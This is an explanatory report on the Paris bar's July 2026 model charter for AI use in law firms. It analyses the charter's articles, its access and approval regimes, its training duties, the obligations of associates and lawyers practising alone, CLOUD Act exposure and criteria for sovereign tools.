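# The Paris bar's model AI charter for law firms (July 2026)

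## The Paris bar and the adoption of the charter

On 21 July 2026 the Council of the Order, the elected council that governs the Paris bar, adopted a model charter on the use of artificial intelligence in law firms. The charter is a template. A firm fills in the blanks, chooses between alternative clauses, and has each of its lawyers sign the result before they use AI at work. *Une charte d’utilisation de l’IA pour les avocats*, published by the French IT magazine L'Informaticien two days after the vote, reports that members of the Council drafted the text with the bar's staff and offered it to every firm in Paris. Boero (2026) reports in *Les avocats ont désormais leur charte IA à Paris* that the framework is not binding.

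Firms do not have to use the charter. The Council meant it as a reference on professional ethics and left firms free to add their own constraints. They can also add provisions for employees and trainees, since the model text addresses only lawyers. However, a lawyer who signs a firm's completed version makes commitments to that firm, and much of the charter restates duties that every Paris lawyer already has.

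### The bar, its rules and professional secrecy

The Paris bar (Ordre des avocats de Paris) registers, represents and disciplines the lawyers of Paris, who make up a large share of the French profession. Its members elect its head, the bâtonnier. Louis Degos has held the post since January 2026, with Carine Denoit-Benteux as vice-bâtonnière. Published membership figures vary with the date and with who is counted. The Barreau de Paris' *Livre blanc sur l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), a white paper published in October, gives a figure of 34,000 lawyers. A June 2025 report by the Barreau de Paris (2025) gives more than 36,000, counting honorary members, and La Lettre's *Le barreau de Paris se désengage de Microsoft* (2026) gives 38,000.

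The CNB (Conseil national des barreaux) represents all French lawyers and issues their common rules, the RIN. In the *Résolution concernant la définition de la consultation juridique* (2025), the CNB's general assembly argued that only a competent legal professional can detect an AI tool's errors and take responsibility for the advice. It then told its rules committee to propose an amendment to the RIN requiring lawyers to provide clients with an intellectual service.

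The Paris bar has its own rulebook, the RIBP, which incorporates the RIN and adds local provisions whose numbers begin with the letter P. The Barreau de Paris publishes it as a single 425-page document. Amending it requires more than a vote by the Council. On 16 December 2025 the Council amended three of the Paris provisions, and six days later the bâtonnier notified the chief public prosecutor at the Paris court of appeal by registered letter, citing a 1991 decree (Barreau de Paris, 2025). The charter, by contrast, is a model that the Council recommends, not an amendment to the RIBP.

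AI tools strain professional secrecy more obviously than any other existing duty. A lawyer who pastes a client's letter into an online chatbot sends it to the company that runs the chatbot. Article 66-5 of the law of 31 December 1971 protects secrecy "in all matters", in both advice and defence. Those words come from the first of six resolutions in consultation.avocat.fr's *Assemblée générale extraordinaire de l'Ordre des avocats de Paris*. The bar's members passed the resolutions in January 2026, and its leaders handed them to the justice minister. Article 2 of the RIN uses stronger terms, describing the duty as a matter of public policy that is general, absolute and unlimited in time.

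Article 1 of the RIN sets out the essential principles of the profession. Under article 1.3, lawyers owe clients competence, dedication, diligence and prudence. They must also stay independent, which here means that they cannot let a machine's suggestion replace their own judgement. None of these principles mentions AI, so guidance is needed to apply them to it. Paris lawyers already had some national guidance in the CNB's *La déontologie et l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), a practical guide published in April, three months before the Paris vote.

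### Generative AI, agentic AI and hallucinations

Article 2 of the Barreau de Paris' *Charte relative à l’usage de l’Intelligence Artificielle* defines generative AI as systems that can produce original content, such as text, images or sound, from instructions. It defines agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal autonomously, planning and carrying out several steps in a row without human intervention at each one.

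The difference matters in a law office because an agentic tool gives the lawyer fewer natural opportunities to catch a mistake or notice which documents it has opened. When a lawyer asks a generative tool for a letter to the other side's lawyer, it returns a draft, which somebody reads. An agentic tool given the goal of preparing for a hearing may search for decisions, open documents in the file, write a chronology and save it before anybody looks.

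The CNB glossary defines a hallucination as false or misleading information that an AI system produces but presents as credible. A well-known legal example is a court decision that does not exist. The charter does not use the word, but article 5 warns that a wrong answer can come in assured and coherent prose, so a reader cannot tell it from a right one by reading alone.

### How many lawyers use generative AI

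*L'intelligence artificielle et la profession d'avocat* (Combe, Genty and colleagues, 2025) reports the best figures, which come from a survey that the polling institute Viavoice ran for the CNB. Between 17 April and 27 May 2025, Viavoice emailed 77,598 lawyers from a CNB file and received 4,457 completed questionnaires. It asked them whether they used generative AI "in the context of your professional life". They could answer often, regularly, sometimes, never but would be interested, or never and not interested.

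In all, 62% of the lawyers surveyed said they used generative AI: 15% often, 17% regularly and 30% sometimes. Another 28% did not use it but would be interested in doing so, and 9% were not interested. In Paris, 73% used it, well above the national figure, and 41% did so often or regularly. In bars of up to 100 lawyers, 45% used it. The difference by firm size was even larger, with 86% of lawyers in firms of more than 100 lawyers using it, against 57% of those practising alone.

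The 62% figure may well have been too high for spring 2025. The response rate was 6%, and lawyers interested in AI were probably more willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about it. Viavoice weighted the sample by sex, seniority, region and type of practice, but this does not correct for interest in AI. Use has very likely grown since the survey.

A newer count of the same kind is hard to find. The bar's open commission on AI law and ethics met on 9 June 2026, six weeks before the vote. Its slides, Barreau de Paris' *Commission ouverte Droit & Ethique de l'IA* (2026), still relied on the CNB's 2025 work, and added a forward-looking CNB study from January 2026 for lawyers' views on time saved. The commission also polled its own audience, offering "never", "monthly", "weekly" and "daily" as answers. Those options would have helped clarify what "sometimes" meant a year earlier.

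Which tools lawyers used matters as much for the charter as how many lawyers used them. Among the 3,023 respondents who worked in firms where somebody used generative AI, 64% named ChatGPT, compared with 30% for Doctrine and 27% for GenIA-L, both legal research tools. About half (53%) said their firm used both general and specialist legal tools, and 23% said it used only general ones. The survey did not establish what client information, if any, lawyers entered into these tools.

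Combe and colleagues also had 36 lawyers interviewed at length, and these interviews are more revealing than the survey for anyone drafting a charter. The very large firms had begun to choose tools and set up internal processes, but elsewhere the interviewers found no shared norms or good practices. Use depended on personal initiative and varied even within the same firm. Some lawyers could not say how generative AI differed from their older software; one 28-year-old associate saw no particular difference and added that she was using ChatGPT for the moment. So few interviews can't show how common any of this was, but they are consistent with the survey, in which 74% of lawyers described their own firm as not advanced in its use of generative AI.

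### The guide and the white paper of 2025

The Paris bar at first put much of its effort into getting AI tools to its members. Pierre Hoffman, bâtonnier before Degos, wrote in the white paper that small firms had asked him during his election campaign how they could compete with firms that already had such tools. On 15 October 2024 the bar launched a partnership with the legal publisher Lefebvre Dalloz, which gave the some 14,000 lawyers practising alone or in pairs free use of GenIA-L for a year. Within twelve months the bar had seven such partnerships, most offering discounts or free trials, and it also ran training sessions.

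The Council also approved a good-practice guide, which gives advice on conduct and forms the first annex of the white paper. The Barreau de Paris presented the guide as the first ethical framework of its scale from a French bar. Its four parts cover definitions, professional duties, data protection and intellectual property, and technical requirements. A separate annex has a checklist of questions for suppliers, including whether the tool stores prompts and whether laws such as the US CLOUD Act could give foreign authorities access to the data.

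In the white paper, the bar answered questions that lawyers kept asking its committees, including whether they may upload documents that contain clients' confidential data. It said that lawyers must never disclose data that would identify clients or third parties, but that they can anonymise or pseudonymise the material, describe the case in abstract terms, run a tool locally, or pay for a service that guarantees not to keep the data or train on them.

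The bar also said that a lawyer can be liable for an error made by AI, and that an insurer might refuse to pay if it can show that the lawyer did not check the information. It added that some lawyers might be tempted to limit their liability for AI errors in their fee agreements, but that the validity of such clauses was uncertain. It advised lawyers to prefer tools built for French law, since many others are trained mostly on common-law material.

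All this was advice from the bar to individual lawyers, based on rules that already bind them. It did not settle how a firm should organise itself. The guide described itself as a minimum set of recommendations and suggested that firms supplement it, notably by adopting an internal charter. The Council provided a model charter nine months after the white paper.

### "Vers un barreau souverain" and the July vote

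In between, the bar's leadership changed, and Nicolas Mahassen, Raphaël Dana and Julia Nioré proposed a wider digital strategy. *Stratégie numérique de l'Ordre des avocats du Barreau de Paris* (Mahassen, Dana and Nioré, 2026) sets it out under the title "Vers un barreau souverain" ("Towards a sovereign bar"). Mahassen and Dana are members of the Council, and Nioré directs the bar's digital strategy. They took their proposals to the bâtonnier in February 2026, to a subcommittee in March and to the full Council on 19 May.

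The strategy has five pillars (sovereignty, security, equity, sustainability and exemplarity), but most of its argument concerns sovereignty. Paris lawyers and the bar itself depend heavily on suppliers from outside Europe, especially American ones, and the strategy identifies several dangers in this. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can obtain data from companies under their jurisdiction wherever the data is stored, and encryption does not release a supplier from its legal duty to hand data over. A foreign government could also restrict access to a service or its security updates during a trade or political dispute. Chains of subcontractors are often too complex for a customer to work out whom it depends on. The strategy proposes reducing dependence gradually, rather than dropping American software at once, and preferring tools under European control where possible.

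For the bar itself, the plan included an audit of its technological dependencies, a formal doctrine on sovereignty and an AI tool for its ethics department. In September 2026, La Lettre reported that the bar had voted to abandon a Microsoft product for managing its ethics database and return to an in-house tool.

Mahassen and colleagues called for rules on law firms' use of AI that would build on the white paper and cover data processing, confidentiality and professional liability. They wanted the bar to support firms with tools and reference documents without imposing a single model, which helps to explain why the July text is an adaptable template. They also held that the bar should not act as an intermediary between lawyers and suppliers. This is slightly at odds with the partnerships of the Hoffman years, though Mahassen and colleagues left room for the bar to negotiate offers.

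However, the strategy did not prescribe the charter in its present form. It mentions an AI charter only once, in connection with fee agreements between lawyer and client, and only suggests that the bar might consider the idea. The charter that the Council adopted two months later is an agreement between a firm and its own lawyers. In that respect it looks more like the internal charter that the 2025 guide had recommended.

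The charter mainly added procedures. The guide told lawyers to train, to check a tool's guarantees and to verify its output. The charter makes training and an individual written commitment conditions of access. The firm must choose how it will authorise tools, and every approval is subject to review at least once a year and immediately after certain events. One such event is a change of ownership that brings a supplier under an extraterritorial access law, which echoes the concerns of the May strategy. The charter also lists permitted and prohibited uses, includes an option for internal audits, and defines agentic AI, which the guide does not define.

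The charter omits the earlier supplier checklist and advice on anonymising or pseudonymising documents. Article 5 capitalises "Discrimination" as if it were a defined term, but the definition is in the guide, not the charter. A firm that adopts the charter would benefit from keeping the white paper at hand.

### The articles in order

The charter has a short preamble and fifteen articles, numbered 1 to 14 and then 16. Article 14 refers to the signature clause as article 16, so the gap is more than a typing error in one heading. The drafters may have removed an article late in the process.

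| Article | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose of the charter, and its relation to the RIN, the RIBP, the GDPR and the EU's AI Act |
| 2 | Definitions, including confidential data, generative AI, agentic AI and "users" |
| 3 | Scope: all AI systems that lawyers use in their professional work, whatever their origin or hosting |
| 4 | Access: signature and training, three alternative regimes for authorising tools, review and withdrawal of approval |
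| 5 | General principles: professional secrecy, verification, human control |
| 6 | Prohibited and permitted uses, with room for the firm's own additions |
| 7 | Training, and the firm's contact person for AI |
| 8 | Intellectual property of clients and third parties |
| 9 | Personal data |
| 10 | Security of the firm's information systems |
| 11 | Optional monitoring or internal audit |
| 12 | Responsibility for content and professional liability |
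| 13 | Precedence over the firm's other internal documents on questions of AI |
| 14 | Entry into force and revision |
| 16 | Signature by the firm and the lawyer |

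## What a lawyer agrees to by signing

Paris lawyers take on new obligations only when their firm completes the model charter and they sign it. The Council's vote on 21 July did not itself impose any.

### From model to contract

The Paris bar left many choices to firms, so two lawyers who signed the charter at different firms may have made rather different promises.

Article 4 requires the lawyer's express, individual and written agreement before any use of an AI system. A partner can't accept on behalf of a team, and an email announcing that the charter now applies isn't enough. Article 16 repeats the condition and requires the firm to keep a signed copy in the lawyer's file.

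Taken literally, this condition is very wide. Article 3 covers every AI system lawyers use professionally, including tools built into other software, and the definition in article 2 closely follows the broad one in the EU's AI Act. A lawyer who has not signed would have to avoid machine translation, the word processor's AI assistant and arguably the spam filter. Nobody is likely to enforce the charter over spam filters, but it clearly covers legal research databases with AI features.

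Almost every duty in the charter falls on "users", and a contract binds only the people who sign it. A lawyer who refuses to sign and uses a chatbot anyway therefore hasn't breached the charter. The firm would have to rely instead on its control over its own systems, its other agreements with that lawyer, or professional rules.

Article 13 makes the charter contractually binding, although the signatures of the firm and the lawyer would probably do that anyway. If the charter contradicts another of the firm's internal documents, such as an IT charter or a confidentiality policy, the charter's provisions on AI prevail. This can loosen a firm's rules as well as tighten them. For example, if an old IT policy bans online translation but the signed charter allows translation with a human check, the lawyer may translate with an approved tool. Where there is no contradiction, the other documents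 still apply, and article 10 requires users to follow the firm's security policies.

The precedence clause probably doesn't apply to an associate's contract with the firm. Article 13's examples are documents that a firm writes by itself, whereas an associate negotiates and signs a contract. A signed charter also cannot override the RIN or the RIBP. The Barreau de Paris' *Modèles de contrats de collaboration et de travail entre avocats*, a set of model contracts for associates, likewise lets firms adapt the models but not take away rights that associates have under the professional rules.

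Despite its title, article 14 gives no date of entry into force, so a signed charter presumably takes effect on the date written above the signatures. The firm can update the text when technology, the law or its own experience changes. It must formally communicate any substantial revision and have each lawyer sign again.

The charter does not define "substantial", and a firm can change a good deal without collecting new signatures. Article 6 lets it extend the lists of permitted and prohibited uses by internal instruction. Under article 4, the AI officer can withdraw an approved tool at any time, and lawyers must stop using it as soon as they are told. A lawyer who signs agrees to both in advance. A firm that stops allowing online tools and permits only its own would surely need new signatures, while adding one prohibited use probably would not require them. The charter also leaves open what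 happens if a lawyer rejects a revision. Article 16 suggests that they lose access to AI tools until they sign, but they could argue that the earlier agreement continues.

### Training before and after access

To get access to AI tools, a lawyer must sign the charter and, under article 4, complete suitable training "as defined by this charter". Article 7 describes regular training that the firm undertakes to provide, covering how the tools work, how to write prompts, the legal, ethical and technical risks, the GDPR, confidentiality and algorithmic bias. It doesn't define an entry course, set a number of hours or require a test. A firm could therefore meet the condition with an hour-long video, or keep its lawyers off AI tools for a month until a course is ready.

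After gaining access, lawyers must still take an active part in the training on offer, follow changes in the rules, and train regularly on the features, limits and legal risks of the systems they use. That last requirement appears twice in article 7, presumably by accident. The firm can also make its internal guides compulsory reading.

The bar's model contract limits what AI training can cost self-employed associates. The firm must give them time for continuing training without reducing their pay. If they leave, it can't ask them to repay the cost unless the training was exceptionally long and expensive, which few AI courses will be.

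### The AI literacy duty in the AI Act

Firms also have a training duty under article 4 of the AI Act, and its wording changed within days of the Paris vote. The duty falls on "deployers", meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new versions. The old version required deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others using AI on their behalf. The new version requires them to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

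The change came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July. According to its recitals, strict obligations did not suit every kind of deployer and added to the burden on smaller enterprises in particular. The new wording took effect on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, so the stricter version still applied when the Council voted on 21 July.

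The charter's training requirements are now noticeably stricter than the AI Act's. By signing the charter, a lawyer accepts a personal duty to train and may not use AI before doing so. The Act places its duty only on the firm and doesn't make training a condition of access. Official German guidance, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, confirms that the Act doesn't require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. The German regulator has no authority over Paris firms, but it is interpreting the same text. It recommends that organisations keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a failure of care, especially where harm results. The charter doesn't require training records, and a firm could usefully add that requirement.

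The charter's training commitment is narrower than the Act's duty because it covers only lawyers. The Act's duty extends to everybody who uses AI on the firm's behalf, which would include secretaries and trainees. The Bundesnetzagentur reads this as including contractors, so the duty would also cover self-employed associates working on the firm's cases. A firm that adopts the model unchanged and lets its secretaries use AI still has to address their training.

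### Reporting problems and accepting audits

Lawyers who sign also agree to report problems, and whom they tell depends on the problem. Article 7 requires them to report without delay any difficulty in using AI, presumably to the contact person the firm names under the same article. Doubts about data protection go to the data protection officer or the firm's GDPR contact, and suspected security breaches go to whoever runs IT. For other doubts, article 13 invites lawyers to ask the management or the AI officer. In a firm of five, one partner will probably fill all these roles.

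Article 11 lets the firm set up monitoring or internal audits to check how lawyers use AI and to keep that use traceable. A lawyer who signs accepts that this may happen without knowing what form it will take, because the article doesn't set rules on what an auditor may read, how long the firm may keep its logs or whether lawyers get notice of an audit. The GDPR sets some limits, since a record of what a named lawyer typed is personal data. The firm would still be wise to add its own rules on these points before asking anyone to sign.

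### Lawyers only

The charter defines users as members of the firm who practise as lawyers. The definition includes partners, whom article 12 names alongside associates, so a managing partner who signs for the firm should sign again as a user. It excludes secretaries, paralegals and trainees. Articles 7 and 13 refer more loosely to "members of the firm", but this wording can't create a contractual duty for people who never signed.

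Firms can add rules for staff who are not lawyers, whereas the model from the French-speaking bar of Brussels, OFABB's *Charte d'utilisation responsable des outils d'intelligence artificielle* (2026), covers them by default. In a Paris firm that adds no such rules, only the lawyers promise not to paste a client's letter into an unapproved chatbot. Professional secrecy still protects the letter, but the firm has no signed commitment from its secretaries, who are among the people most likely to handle it.

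### An associate's own clients

A self-employed associate may have clients of their own, and the charter's articles on scope are inconsistent about whether it covers work for those clients. Suppose an associate at a firm that allows only approved tools uses her own subscription to another AI service to draft a letter for her own client. She has broken the charter under Article 3, which applies it to AI used in a lawyer's professional activity, but not under Article 14, which applies it to AI used in the *firm's* professional activity. Article 1 refers to use "within the firm", which might depend on whether she was in the office.

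The narrower reading seems better when an associate uses her own tools. The bar's model contract rules out any relationship of subordination between firm and associate, and entitles her to the time she needs to develop her own practice. A firm that could veto the software she uses for her own clients would have some control over that practice. The firm has a much stronger reason for a veto when she uses its computers or subscriptions, because a mistake there could expose its clients too.

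The model contract also requires the firm to let associates use all its facilities for their own clients, free of charge and without restriction, under normal conditions of use. The list of examples includes the telephone, fax and internet access and ends with "etc.", so it very likely covers an AI subscription. It seems the firm could ask for a signature and some training first as a normal condition of use, but could not reserve the subscription for its own cases.

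Audits are harder to reconcile with the firm's obligations to the associate. If she uses the firm's AI tool for her own client, the firm's logs will contain that client's information. Under the Barreau de Paris model contract, the firm must keep correspondence about her own cases strictly confidential and may not use its content for any purpose. The bar evidently wrote this clause with email in mind, but the reason for it applies equally to prompts, and an auditor who reads a week of them could easily breach it. When she leaves, the firm must also give her the electronic files on her own clients if she asks, and destroy its copies. Those files plausibly include chat histories. Separate workspaces for associates' own clients, with audits there limited to which tool they used and when, would avoid most of these problems.

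The firm and the associate must send the bar any amendment to their contract within fifteen days of signing it. The charter doesn't make clear whether it counts as an amendment. If the firm attaches it to the contract or uses it to change the associate's terms, it is safer to send it in. Firms can already attach another voluntary text, the LGBTI+ inclusion charter that the bar adopted in June 2024, to their associates' contracts.

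### A lawyer practising alone

The signature page has one line for the firm and one for the user. A lawyer who practises alone, in their own name, would sign both, and nobody can make a contract with themselves. A lawyer who practises through a one-person company could technically sign for the company and as the user, but would be the only person able to complain of a breach.

For these lawyers the charter can only serve as a written personal policy. They may still find it useful as a checklist, or to show a client who asks how they use AI. But its safeguards are designed for at least two people. A lone practitioner would have to request the tool as its user, approve it as AI officer and check the result as auditor. This is a large limitation because so many Paris lawyers practise alone or in pairs.

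The AI Act does not fill the gap. A lawyer practising alone counts as a deployer, since the definition includes natural persons. But the literacy duty concerns staff and other people acting on the deployer's behalf, so a lawyer with no staff has nobody to train. The lawyer's existing duty of competence still applies, with or without a charter. Once the lawyer takes on an associate, the two can sign a charter that binds them both.

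### What can follow from a breach

The charter sets no penalties of its own. It lets the AI officer suspend a tool but gives no express power to suspend a person. A lawyer who has not completed the required training, however, has no right of access. Any other consequences of a breach come from contract law and professional discipline.

When a contract is breached, article 1217 of the French Civil Code lets the injured party seek performance, termination or damages, among other remedies. Damages require a loss, and a firm would struggle to show that it lost anything because an associate missed a training session. The firm can also be in breach, since it undertakes to provide regular training and to tell lawyers without delay when it withdraws a tool. If it blames an associate for misusing a tool it never trained her on, she could reasonably answer that the firm broke its own commitment to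 train her.

The more realistic threat to an associate is losing the position. Under the model contract, either side can end the relationship with at least three months' notice, rising with seniority to a maximum of six. The firm can end it without notice only for a serious and flagrant breach of professional rules. Breaching the charter would not by itself meet that test, but uploading a client's confidential file to a public chatbot might, because it could also violate professional secrecy. Disputes over the contract go to the bâtonnier after a compulsory attempt at conciliation.

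Breaking the charter is not in itself a disciplinary offence, because the charter isn't part of the Barreau de Paris rulebook, where Article P.72 deals with the conduct that exposes a lawyer to sanctions. But the same act can still break one of the rulebook's own rules, such as those on secrecy or competence. The lawyer's signature could then count against them as evidence that they knew the risk. Article 16 of the charter treats copies of it as "sufficient and irrefutable" proof of each side's commitments.

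According to JSS's *Disciplinaire des avocats* (2026), the CNB adopted a reform proposal on 9 October that would give complainants a larger part in the disciplinary process. Complainants could include a client whose documents had ended up in a chatbot.

### A flexible model or binding rules

A flexible text makes sense partly because the subject changes so fast. The Ordre des avocats aux Conseils is the professional body for lawyers who plead before France's supreme courts. Its *Recommandation n°2026-01* (2026) presents its guidance on AI as a first general approach that will need regular revision as courts and firms gain experience. If the Council had copied the AI Act's wording on the AI literacy duty into a binding rule on 21 July, the rule would have differed from the Act within a week. Firms also vary greatly in size, and a firm of three lawyers has no use for the kind of approval committee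 that suits a firm of 200. The most important duties, such as secrecy and competence, already bind everybody.

However, the firms that adopt a voluntary charter are likely to be those that need it least. The CNB's 2025 interviews suggest that the very large firms had already begun to set up their own procedures. Clients also cannot easily tell which firms have adopted a charter. Binding rules are easier to update across the profession. Under the model contract, later changes to the RIN apply automatically to associates' existing contracts, whereas a signed charter must be signed again after every substantial revision.

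The bar's model contracts for associates are an annex to the RIBP, and the bar describes them as a minimum set of guarantees that firms can adapt. It could treat AI similarly, with a short rule requiring lawyers to train before they use AI on client work, and leave approval procedures and audits to each firm. The rule would also cover lawyers practising alone, for whom the present signature requirement does nothing. This seems better than making all fifteen articles binding or leaving them all optional.

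L'Informaticien predicted in July that the charter would spread to other bars. A brief search in early December 2026 found no firm or other bar that had announced using it. This is only weak evidence of low uptake, because firms have no general duty to publish a signed charter or file it with the bar.

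## How a firm approves an AI tool and withdraws approval

Article 4 of the charter offers firms three options for deciding which AI tools their lawyers may use. The first limits lawyers to tools that the firm has built or audited, the second allows online tools under conditions, and the third requires permission case by case. A firm could combine them, for example by requiring audited tools for client files while allowing other online tools for general research.

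### Three access regimes

Under the first regime, lawyers may use only tools that the firm has developed or expressly approved. Each tool must first be audited for security, confidentiality, and compliance with the GDPR and the profession's ethical rules. The Paris bar's text doesn't specify who carries out the audit or makes the final decision, so the firm has to settle both. This regime suits firms with IT and compliance staff who can question a supplier, and any firm whose lawyers want to put client files into AI. The work depends more on the number of tools than on the number of lawyers, so a firm of three has to complete the same audit as a firm of 200 for the same tool, with far fewer people.

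The second regime lets lawyers use online tools that the firm has neither built nor approved, if they meet all three conditions. They must enter no confidential or sensitive data, and a human must check every result. The remaining condition, which is badly drafted, requires prior approval by the AI officer "or" sufficient guarantees on security, reuse of data and GDPR-compliant hosting. Read literally, this lets each lawyer judge a supplier's guarantees alone, and the firm may never learn which tools its lawyers use.

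This regime suits lawyers who practise alone and small firms that mainly want help with abstract legal questions. A firm with several lawyers would do better to change the "or" to "and", or at least have its lawyers tell the AI officer which tools they have chosen.

Under the third regime, a lawyer makes a reasoned request and the AI officer decides after analysing the legal, technical and ethical risks. The charter suggests that a partner, a compliance manager or an AI committee act as the AI officer. It doesn't explain whether "case" means a tool, a lawyer or a client matter. The regime works best for a medium-sized firm with few requests, or for one with very sensitive work, such as criminal defence, where a tool may be acceptable for some files but not others. In a large firm, requests would soon pile up, and lawyers who wait two weeks for an answer may use AI tools on their phones without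 approval.

### Security requirements

Article 10 applies to every tool, whichever regime the firm has chosen. A tool must offer sufficient security, for example through two-factor authentication, encryption, activity logs and a password policy. Lawyers must avoid unrecognised or unprotected platforms and insecure devices. Security updates must be installed without delay. Under article 4, lawyers log in with their professional credentials to tools that the firm has authorised or built, so that the firm can control and trace access.

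These demands are fairly modest, and many consumer chatbots could meet most of them. The CNB guide is more specific. It recommends strong encryption such as AES-256, with the firm holding the key, as well as prompt deletion and frequent security tests. It also says the supplier's employees should have no access to lawyers' data, or only strictly limited access. A firm can write these recommendations into article 10, which the bar invites it to adapt to its existing security policy.

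### Review and suspension

Approval is never final. The AI officer must review each approved tool at least once a year, and the firm can choose a shorter interval. Three kinds of event also require an immediate review:

- a change in the ownership or control of the tool's publisher, subcontractor or host that may bring it under an extraterritorial access law to which it was not subject at the time of approval;
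- a change in the terms of use, data policy, hosting location or subcontractors that could undermine the security, confidentiality or GDPR compliance on which the firm based its approval;
- a change in the law or professional rules that makes the original guarantees insufficient.

After any of these events, the officer has to review the tool again, but it stays approved unless the officer suspends or withdraws it. The officer can also suspend a tool without waiting for a review, and lawyers get no transition period, even if they are halfway through a piece of work.

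The review covers an "approval or authorisation" granted to a tool. Under the second access regime, a lawyer may have relied only on the supplier's guarantees. In that case nobody granted either, and it is unclear what the officer would review or withdraw.

### A French tool whose host changes hands

Suppose a firm of twelve lawyers approves a drafting tool in January under the first regime. The tool's French publisher rents servers in France from a French hosting company. In June, a US company buys the hosting company. The servers stay where they are, and the publisher's terms don't change.

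The ownership trigger applies because it covers hosts as well as publishers, and the purchase may expose the host to US law for the first time. Possible exposure is enough, so the officer doesn't have to predict what an American judge would decide. The trigger for changed terms, hosting or subcontractors probably doesn't apply. Without the ownership trigger, the firm could have waited until its annual review the following January.

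However, the officer first has to find out about the sale. The firm's contract is with the publisher, and the charter doesn't bind the publisher or its subcontractor. The GDPR requires the publisher to give notice before it adds or replaces a subcontractor, but this is the same subcontractor under a new owner. A firm that wants to rely on the trigger should require its suppliers, by contract, to report changes of ownership, both their own and those of every subcontractor in the chain.

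### How the CLOUD Act reaches data in Europe

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018, added a section to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. The section requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal process.

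The older way to get evidence from abroad is through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state asks another to collect it. The United States made its first such treaty in 1977, with Switzerland, because its investigators knew where evidence was but couldn't get it (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020, *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*). An order under the CLOUD Act goes directly to the provider, so French authorities may have no part in it.

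The US Justice Department defended the CLOUD Act in a white paper in April 2019. Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act* summarises its main reassurances, which are that the Act covers only companies already under US jurisdiction and that American courts can be expected to weigh both countries' interests if an order conflicts with foreign law. This offers a French lawyer only limited comfort, because professional secrecy in France is general and absolute, and an American court could still order disclosure after weighing those interests.

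In the June example, the American buyer is clearly under US jurisdiction, but its new French subsidiary may not be. The question is then whether the parent controls the data on the subsidiary's servers. To decide control in other contexts, some American courts have asked whether a company has a legal right to the data, and others whether it could get the data in practice. If the parent's engineers can log in to the French servers, it would be hard to argue that the parent has no control.

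The risk varies greatly between files. US prosecutors are unlikely to take an interest in a lease dispute in Lyon, but they may well in a French company under investigation for corruption or breach of sanctions. Its lawyers' notes would be among the most sensitive documents in the case.

### What encryption can prevent

Encrypting data in transit protects them against interception, and encrypting them in storage protects them if a disk is stolen, but a supplier that holds the key can still decrypt the data and hand them over. If only the firm holds the key, the supplier can hand over only unreadable text.

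The US Justice Department's white paper acknowledged that the CLOUD Act does not solve the problem encryption poses for investigators, according to HSF Kramer's *US DOJ Issues White Paper Addressing CLOUD Act* (2019). The department also called the Act "encryption neutral", according to Willkie's *DOJ Offers Guidance on the CLOUD Act* (2019).

Encrypting documents under the firm's own key protects them less when the firm uses AI tools, because a model on an ordinary cloud server needs readable text. Stored documents can stay encrypted, but the tool has to decrypt whatever it sends to the model, so the key protects them much better than it protects the document a lawyer is currently asking about.

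Deleting data quickly reduces the remaining risk, since a supplier can't hand over text it no longer has. The Conseil national des barreaux's *Grille de lecture* (2025), a comparison of legal AI tools, describes such a policy at the legal publisher Jus Mundi. Data that its assistant sent to Microsoft's servers were to be deleted as soon as the answer came back, leaving nothing to hand over in response to a later CLOUD Act request. A law firm would find it hard to verify the deletion.

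### What the officer can do in June

The officer first decides whether to suspend the tool while asking questions. If lawyers have been using it on client files, suspension is the safer choice. The officer then needs to know who holds the encryption keys, whether the new parent's staff can reach the servers, how long prompts stay there, and whether the publisher intends to change host. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the officer can withdraw approval or restrict the tool to work that involves no client information.

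The publisher might move to another French host in September. That would end the new exposure, but it would also change the hosting and a subcontractor, so the officer may have to do another review.

Withdrawing approval doesn't delete what lawyers entered in the spring. The host's later change of ownership doesn't make their earlier use unlawful, but an American order in July could still reach the stored data. Article 4 preserves the need to check that earlier processing was lawful, but doesn't mention deletion. The GDPR does require a supplier to delete or return any personal data it processed for the firm once the service ends. The firm should save the work it needs and then ask for deletion, including from backups.

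### Sovereign tools and the CNB's criteria

The bar's May 2026 strategy report contains a stricter test than the charter. Mahassen and colleagues call a tool sovereign if a provider hosts and operates it in the EU, under the exclusive control of an entity established there. All data, including operating and support data, must be stored and processed in the EU, and the security measures must meet European rules. They offer this definition pending a formal doctrine and describe it as close to the wording that emerged from the bar's internal debates.

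A French subsidiary of an American company is established in the EU, but it is hardly in "exclusive" control if its parent can give it instructions. Under this definition, the tool in the example would stop being sovereign in June, even though no data had moved.

The CNB guide asks lawyers to consider four things, in this order:

1. where the clients' data are: France, or failing that the EU;
2. the nationality of the company that owns those servers: French, or failing that European, and in any case not subject to an extraterritorial access law;
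3. where the data of the underlying language model are, with the same preference for France and then the EU;
4. the nationality of the company that owns the model's servers, on the same terms as for the clients' data.

According to the guide, American companies fail the nationality test under current US law. If foreign access is the main concern, nationality should take priority over location, because a server in Paris gives little protection from the CLOUD Act when an American company owns it. Location matters more for the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU.

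The guide adds a precondition that the tool must not reuse data for training or send any data to the language model. The ban on sending data can't be meant literally, since a model has to receive a question to answer it.

Few tools would have passed all four tests when the CNB compared them. The CNB grid entries below are from March 2025, and suppliers may have changed their arrangements since.

| Tool | Language model and its host | Host of the clients' data |
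|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft Azure | Amazon (AWS), Frankfurt |
| GenIA-L | GPT-4o on Microsoft Azure, France | Microsoft Azure, France |
| Juri'Predis | Mistral on Microsoft Azure | DigitalOcean, Netherlands and Germany |
| Jus AI Assistant | GPT-4o on Microsoft Azure | OVH, France |
| Lexbase | Open-source models on its own servers and AWS; Mistral on Microsoft Azure for some functions | Its own servers and AWS, Paris |

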